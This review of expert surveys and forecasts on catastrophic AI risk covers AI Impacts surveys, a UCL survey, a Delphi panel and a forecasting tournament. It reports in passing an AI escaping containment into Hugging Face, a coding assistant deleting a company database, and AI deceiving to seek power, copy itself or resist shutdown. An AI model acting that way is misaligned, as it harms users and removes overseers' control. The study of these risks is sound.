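Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take a survey in 2023 after reading its questions. He told *Scientific American*, for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe AI is an existential risk. He pointed to those that tell respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

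The instruction to assume that such machines will exist belongs to the older question with five outcomes. The three wordings about extinction and disempowerment do not contain it, so someone who thinks such machines impossible could answer 0%. In 2023 the mean answer was also lower with the assumption (9%) than without it (14% to 19%, depending on the wording), the opposite of what Dietterich's point would suggest.

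The format of the questions may explain the difference in average answers. Respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, while those asked only about a terrible outcome aren't reminded of them. If so, asking about catastrophe on its own raises the average answer by several points, which supports Dietterich's broader complaint that the questions steer people towards worry. The effect on the typical respondent is smaller, as the median was 5% for both the five-outcome question and two of the three wordings that asked only about catastrophe.

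Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism or describing what the AI could do. The objection is fair, because two respondents who both answer 10% may be imagining quite different events. But naming a mechanism does not necessarily lead to lower estimates, since respondents who read about an inability to control AI gave higher ones.

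Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. She also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. AI Impacts publishes its questions, so readers can judge the wording whatever the organisers' motives.

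### How far to trust the numbers

Critics also doubt that AI researchers can forecast at all, and Grace and colleagues largely agree. Their respondents are experts in building AI but have no known skill at prediction, and the survey contains several signs that their forecasts may be unreliable.

Surveys that asked about almost the same event in two ways got very different dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023, the first group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, and the second group's gave an even chance by 2116. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. AI Impacts does not know the cause, though it notes that the questions about occupations first had respondents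 consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Respondents who were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Estimates of the probability of disaster may depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others (2023) in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in per cent. If AI researchers respond the same way, an answer of 5% could be just a way of saying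 "very unlikely".

Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny fraction of a per cent. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI have presumably had time to compare it with other unlikely dangers, yet they give similar or somewhat higher numbers than other researchers. These points make a true median of one in a million implausible, but it could still be 1% or 2%, and forecasters with good records tend to give lower estimates than AI researchers do.

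Grace and colleagues note in the survey's defence that averaging many guesses can cancel out individual mistakes. This only works when the mistakes point in different directions. If most respondents have read the same news stories or reacted to the same leading phrase, their shared error will remain in the average however many people take part.

Grace writes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously, which would be a good reason for everyone else to worry less. Half of the respondents put the risk at 10%, which is enough to disprove this assumption even if none of them can forecast accurately.

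### Who answers and who does not

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and in 2024 about 10% did. Grace defends the 2023 rate as normal for a survey of this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of about 10% for a mailing list of more than 20,000 people. This answers the charge that the survey was badly run, but the sample could still be biased if the people who ignored the email would have answered differently.

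AI Impacts took several steps to avoid overrepresenting researchers worried about AI risk. For example, its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only a quarter of respondents answered a particular wording of a question because AI Impacts randomly assigned the others to a different wording. Critics have sometimes mistaken this for refusal to answer.

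Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. This is the best evidence against selection bias, since people who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. Only 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, which limits how many committed safety researchers could have taken part.

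This does not account for researchers who did not take part because they find the subject silly, since they are missing from every group. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 explained, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of more immediate problems. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common that attitude is.

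The 2024 median is particularly sensitive to who responded. Across the three wordings, 51 of every 100 respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. For every 100 respondents, adding three people who would have answered 1% would bring the median below 10% but barely change the mean.

Other imbalances in the 2023 survey are easier to measure. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the two imbalances bias the results in opposite directions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey also leaves out AI ethics conferences, and that senior people with full inboxes are less likely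 to reply. Mitchell had ignored the invitation for roughly that reason.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. The effect on the estimates is hard to predict. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Including more company staff might therefore have produced earlier forecast dates and more concern about risk. But the UCL survey found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

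A sample can also be obviously biased. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the general wording. Their mean before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, which probably explains most of the difference. They also answered more than two years after the AI researchers, gave ranges instead of exact figures, and saw a question with a few extra words.

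*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question in its general wording. The models' agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence, because they learned from human writing that very probably includes these surveys and years of argument about them.

### An open question about worries

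O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the UCL survey and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see into the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. This is partly unfair to AI Impacts, which reports how widely its answers vary and counts forecasting among its respondents' weaknesses. But a respondent asked only about extinction cannot reply that something else matters more.

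O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to an online repository, and collected answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. A British university ran the survey, but the respondents in the analysed sample worked in at least 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom. Respondents were not paid. The survey covered a broader population than that of AI Impacts, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool.

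To the question about the one thing that most worried them, 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. These are the most common categories and those closest to loss of human power:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
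| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human in the loop (too little human oversight) | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the 3.4% figure and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a future superintelligence. But their categories split up the fear of losing power to AI. Their example of existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". They put a response about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a second category, and one about high-stakes decisions by AI whose goals may not match ours in a third. Together, existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control account for up to 8.4% of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. That is about as many as misinformation. Merging misuse and malicious use would similarly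 give a total of up to 20%, so loss of power is still a minority concern, though more common than the 3.4% suggests.

The conclusion about normal technology also goes beyond the data. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the questionnaire did not define the term. Many of them must expect AI to become far more than a normal technology but still worry more about something else.

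About half of one group gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, while 3% of another named it as their main worry. These results are compatible because people can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity this century, but also be certain that criminals already use AI for fraud and have a parent who lost money to a cloned voice last month. This researcher would sincerely answer "10%" when asked for a probability and "scams" when asked what is most worrying. Among 100 such people, the median answer to the first question would be 10%, and nobody would mention catastrophe in answer to the second.

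How much people worry about a harm depends on its probability, but also on how near it is, whether it has happened to someone they know, and whether they think they could prevent it. People also answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so a researcher who has not thought about extinction for months will not mention it. A direct question makes everyone consider extinction, including people who have never done so and make up a number on the spot. The open question therefore probably understates how many researchers take the risk seriously, and the direct one may make their estimates seem firmer than they are.

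The AI Impacts survey also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The respondents' median estimate of catastrophe was 10%, yet they expressed much more concern about misinformation than about misaligned AI, as the UCL respondents did. This suggests that the surveys differ more in what they measured than in whom they reached.

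In the 2023 round, respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

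### Why researchers disagree

Researchers' answers vary widely. In every round, some put the chance of catastrophe at or near zero and others put it above 25%, although they attend the same conferences and read the same papers.

Severin Field, one of the interviewers of the 25 leading researchers, had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about the risk, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The experts fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may be unable to control. To the first group, "human inability to control" AI hardly makes sense as a cause of disaster.

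Field also found that many experts did not know the basic arguments for concern. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

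Sceptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments while those who find the premise absurd have no reason to. Field's survey measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The AI Impacts data suggest that knowledge has only a modest effect, since people who had thought little about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else, and those who had thought a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. A trial that taught the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and then compared the two halves would be more informative.

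Researchers' worries also vary with their expectations about the technology. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype, at 10% against 2%. Someone who thinks machines will never match people at most things has little reason to fear losing power to them.

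Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the concerns they raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that companies would make rapid progress in secret. Both concerns are at least as much about who controls AI as about whether humans can control it at all.

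Researchers have also disagreed about what to do. AI Impacts asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9% in a year. Opinion may have moved further since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing their results does not measure how much opinion has changed.

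## A Delphi study that compared 24 risks from AI

In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts estimated how much harm 24 risks from AI would do by 2030. On average, the 125 experts who rated misalignment gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 9% chance if they took sensible precautions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The core team works at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in Australia.

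The general risk panels scored AI as one broad item, while these experts compared 24 risks from AI with one another. Three of the 24 are close to loss of human power. The team counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the percentages measure something very different from the chance of extinction.

### How the experts answered

The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that members of the team had helped compile from 74 earlier classifications. They include discrimination, fraud, unemployment, cyberattacks and the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

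For each risk, the experts read a definition and then divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each was to occur over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no new measures against AI's risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

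The points are also used to calculate each risk's mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on the five levels has a mean severity of 2.55.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. In a separate question, all 272 experts saw the whole list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most.

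The team ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw how the panel had answered, read one another's anonymous comments and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

### The risks nearest to loss of human power

The experts read these definitions, here slightly shortened:

- Misalignment, which the list calls "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values": AI systems act against ethical standards or human goals, especially those of their designers or users. They may use manipulation or deception to seek power or to spread copies of themselves.
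- Loss of human agency and autonomy: people delegate key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce human control. People may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally weaker.
- Dangerous capabilities: AI systems develop or receive abilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm, such as deception, weapons development, cyberattack and self-proliferation. The harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction.

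The table compares them with environmental harm and with power centralization, the list's term for a few people or organisations gaining power and wealth through AI.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Share naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 125 | at most 3.44 | 17% | 9% | 18% |
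| Loss of human agency | 127 | at most 3.44 | over 5% | 5% to 10% | at most 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | at most 3.44 | 17% | 12% | at most 21.6% |

The limits in the table follow from the rankings. For example, loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, so its mean severity was at most 3.44, the mean for the risk in fifth place. The 17% for environmental harm and the 18% for misalignment come from the trade news site PPC Land. Its article wrongly names fraud instead of weapons and cyberattacks as the most common top concern, so these two figures are a little less certain than the others.

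The chance of catastrophe is more useful than mean severity for judging an existential risk. Competitive dynamics, the danger that a race between companies or states leads them to release unsafe systems, had the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, 3.49. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance.

Each expert had three choices among the 24 risks, so the average risk was a top concern for at most 12.5% of the panel. Misalignment was a top concern for 18%, and more experts chose power centralization. Similarly, the leading researchers interviewed in 2025 talked more about concentrated power than about uncontrollable AI.

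None of the items matches loss of control exactly. Misalignment comes closest to an AI system escaping its makers' control, but it also covers small failures. One expert's example was a coding assistant that deletes part of a company's database while trying to finish its task, at a cost of perhaps a few thousand dollars.

Of the 24 risks, loss of human agency is the closest to a gradual handover of power, although much of its definition is about individual lives. One expert who rated it was thinking of people who rely on chatbots for emotional support and of a possible rise in suicides. Another had gradual disempowerment in mind and gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. The averages combine both kinds of answer.

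"Dangerous capabilities" is the least specific of the three, because it includes harm by people who misuse AI. It also overlaps with the item for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say an AI helping someone make a biological weapon could belong in either item.

### What the environmental item covers

"Environmental harm" here means damage done by AI, through the electricity its data centres use, the materials in its hardware and the carbon emissions from making that hardware. It excludes climate change from other sources, such as cars, farms and steelworks. A climate scientist who thought global warming the gravest threat of the century could give this item a low score because AI causes only a small part of that warming. The study therefore doesn't show whether experts fear AI more than climate change.

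Some experts may have rated the wider environmental problem anyway. One described environmental risk as already severe without AI, which "adds a significant portion", and doubted that anyone would tackle it in the current political situation. Another argued that insurers were extremely vulnerable because natural disasters are changing too fast for their models, but those changes come mostly from climate change in general. A third thought that the harm would stay minor or moderate at companies that manage their energy use well.

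Misalignment and environmental harm both started at about 17%. With mitigations, misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%, and environmental harm by 5 points to 12%. Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some risks fell more than others: the experts may have thought them easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or a high starting figure may have left more room to fall. The third reason cannot explain this difference, because the two risks started almost level.

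The gap between 9% and 12% could also be chance, and it is too small to show that misalignment is the easier problem. Different people rated the two risks, and only 34 rated environmental harm. With 120 raters, the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual ran from 16.9% to 26.4%, and an interval based on 34 people would probably be wider.

The experts may not have had the same mitigations in mind either. The team kept its description of them short because it worried that details, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. One expert who rated misalignment read "cost-effective" broadly, counting on methods for detecting scheming AI and on slower AI progress in general. Others thought current approaches would reduce the risk only slightly.

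### What counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, describes a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached.

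One expert gave an example of how broad this definition is. If a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which is about the threshold for a catastrophe. The expert noted that this could happen in a future that is good for people overall. The same category includes human extinction, which, unlike unemployment, is irreversible.

Two experts can therefore both put 17 points on "catastrophic" while holding very different beliefs. One might see a 17% chance that misaligned AI will cost the world $100 billion through botched software and bad trades, and no chance that it will end humanity. The other might see a 17% chance of extinction and otherwise expect hardly any harm.

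The levels also don't match well across kinds of harm. An authoritarian takeover of one country counts as "severe", one level below a $100 billion loss. Only "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such a lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Permanent loss of power to AI has no column of its own. Experts who feared it had to place it under democratic norms, civil rights or physical harm, where the top level includes an "existential threat to humanity".

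It is also unclear whether the experts were meant to add up losses over the five years. Two comments, one about cyberattacks and one about scams, put the financial threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because that makes $100 billion by 2030, and both describe the harm as already catastrophic by that measure. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as a single event. An expert who adds up small losses from thousands of frauds will give a much higher answer than one who imagines a single disaster.

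The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, since some estimates of yearly damage from cybercrime were already above $10 billion. This left a gap between the new threshold and "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and one expert asked where losses in that gap should go.

These problems rule out a direct comparison with estimates of extinction. The panel gave misalignment alone a 17% chance of catastrophe within five years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher's estimate of the chance that all future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit, was 5% in the 2023 survey and 10% in the 2024 survey. Much of the panel's 17% may come from events that the researchers were not asked to consider, so the panel may be less pessimistic than the comparison suggests. Saeri and colleagues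 make the same point about a forecasting tournament that set its threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

The percentages for different risks cannot be added together either. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But a single pandemic made with AI could count under several risks, so the actual chance could be far lower. The experts did not estimate it.

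Saeri and colleagues argue that many rules for managing risk, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. An article from MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, likewise calls the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". This is a strong claim to base on such a broad category. Saeri and colleagues also say that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that experts think the risks are "worth paying attention to now" but not certain to happen.

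### The experts' reasons

The experts most worried about misalignment pointed to AI's growing capabilities. One expected that by 2030 leading models would reliably finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. Systems with that ability could carry out long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and this expert thought their misalignment might go unnoticed at first.

Another expert expected many narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, instead of one superintelligence. Each could go wrong in its own way and do moderate damage, so this expert spread the points more evenly than someone who expects a superintelligence to be either aligned or ruinous.

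One sceptic did not believe that any AI was yet advanced enough to create its own goals, and another attributed the harm to human values that models pick up in training. The expert with the database example replied that an AI does not need to form goals the way people do. The assistant in that example was pursuing its own subtask, which conflicted with what its users wanted. If an AI running laboratory experiments made a similar mistake, it could release a deadly virus.

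That reply removes a dispute about the word "goal", but if every automated mistake counts as misalignment, a high score for misalignment is weaker evidence that experts expect AI to resist human control.

One expert feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents and depend on them too much to "just turn it off". This expert named loss of human agency as a top concern because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within the next five years, even if the outcomes came later. Someone with this view could also give a low chance of catastrophe by 2030 without contradiction. The five-year horizon probably understates slow dangers like this one, and Saeri and colleagues also suspect that the scale made gradual social change harder to picture than an attack.

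### What several rounds add to a single poll

People answering a single poll may disagree only because they understood a question differently. Several rounds let them discover this, as the exchange about goals shows, and consider new arguments. One expert raised the scores for competitive dynamics after reading comments that blamed other disasters on companies cutting corners on safety. Another kept their original estimates for people's overreliance on AI.

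The AI Impacts respondents answered once, without seeing anyone else's reasons. The Delphi panel gave its final answers after some criticism, which makes them better considered, though not necessarily more accurate.

On most risks, the middle of the panel expected "substantial" harm, but individuals still differed sharply over how many points to assign to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement on misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than on risks such as cybercrime, where experts can draw on past cases. They set no test of consensus for the severity ratings, so the 9% for misalignment is an average of differing views rather than a figure the panel agreed on.

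Repeated rounds can also draw answers together for poor reasons. Each expert's previous answers were filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged, and charts of the panel's answers showed whose answers differed from the rest. The experts could read all the comments, but they also received summaries written by AI, and anyone short of time may have relied on those.

### Who was on the panel

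Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. The team contacted 826 experts by email or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

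Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Letting them rate only their own specialities could add to this. The panel members were AI risk specialists with no known forecasting record, and in earlier research such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. All three points suggest the panel's percentages are too high, but the study cannot show by how much.

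The answers are also a year old. In July 2026, eight months after the final round, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The experts who doubted that AI could act against its makers' wishes answered before this report.

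## Forecasts of catastrophe from AI and from other causes

In an early expert survey, participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford guessed how likely various disasters were to cause human extinction before 2100. The median respondent gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of doing so. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology also got 5%, all wars together 4%, an engineered pandemic 2% and nuclear war 1%. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, advised readers to treat these results with caution. The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

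The questionnaire didn't list any environmental risks, so the survey can't show whether these experts feared AI more than climate change. Several respondents added climate disasters and shortages of natural resources in the space for other risks, and some wrote "totalitarian world government" there.

Respondents treated AI differently from the other dangers. The median estimate was 10% for nuclear war killing at least a billion people and 1% for it killing everyone. For AI, both medians were 5%. Many respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

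### How the Persuasion Tournament worked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, was one of its leaders. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked through 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate and other threats.

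The Institute recruited experts through advertisements, university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the Institute, warns that these experts are not a representative sample of their fields.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

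1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could change their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each merged team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and could revise one last time.

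Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

Paying people for accuracy was difficult. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find early events that stand in for the distant ones. There is also the problem that nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. The organisers used three kinds of reward:

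- For questions about 2024 and 2030, they promised prizes for accuracy, payable once the answers were known.
- For later dates, they asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and rewarded those who came closest. This is called reciprocal scoring.
- They gave prizes for written arguments that were persuasive and helped other people forecast better.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that careful people tend to reach similar, roughly correct conclusions, so that predicting their answers requires thinking carefully about the question itself. But if the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake.

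The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (now about 800 million people) within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), probably nothing in recorded history would qualify even as a catastrophe. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. The Delphi panel set a far lower threshold of $100 billion.

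### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median forecast for events by 2100. "Specialists" are experts in the relevant field, such as AI experts for the AI questions.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |
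| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The pathogen rows are the weakest part of the table. The Institute kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the team debates, because discussing them might have given someone ideas for a weapon. It asked about them in separate surveys, and only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final one. The rows about pathogens killing over 1% of people also describe a much smaller disaster than the rows about catastrophe. In the final survey, the superforecasters' median probability of a pathogen killing over 10% of people was 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones.

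Superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Thirty AI experts forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their median was more than five times the superforecasters'. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was eight times as high.

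Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. People in bunkers and on remote islands could survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could search for survivors. The same experts can therefore rank one risk as the most likely cause of a catastrophe and another as the most likely cause of extinction.

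The published estimates have no separate entry for deaths from climate change, which would count only towards the total for all causes. The climate questions were about temperatures, clean energy and carbon capture, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the two groups largely agreed on the extent of warming. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add up to about 8%, while their median for any cause was 9%. Medians need not add up, but the small gap suggests that the superforecasters gave a low probability to a climate catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths in five years.

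The 3% from AI experts covers extinction alone and is not far from the 5% that the median AI Impacts respondent gave in 2022 to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The superforecasters' 0.38% is far below both. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds instead of per cent (see the earlier section on AI researchers). An employee of the Institute thought the answer format would affect tournament participants less, since most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to reasoning about probabilities, but the organisers had not tested this.

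Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still wanted resources spent on it. The organisers asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, Hadshar reports in a summary of the AI results written with the Institute. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. They probably thought that AI risk was receiving too little attention for its size.

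### Why neither group persuaded the other

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasion.

In the teams' written arguments, forecasters with low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They expected people to defend themselves and regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. Forecasters with high estimates expected people to hand over such systems because AI would run them more efficiently. They thought an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown and might need to succeed only once.

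Beliefs about how soon AI would become powerful explain only part of the gap. After the tournament the organisers asked 78 superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who accepted the technology still thought it much less dangerous than the experts did. (These figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the later survey.)

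Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, as in earlier decades, and he could not get them to look at it closely. Other participants, commenting on the Institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates.

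The composition of the groups probably mattered too. According to figures from the full report quoted by readers of the announcement, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. Experts who stayed for the months of debate may well have been more open to the idea of catastrophe from the start than those who left.

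The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

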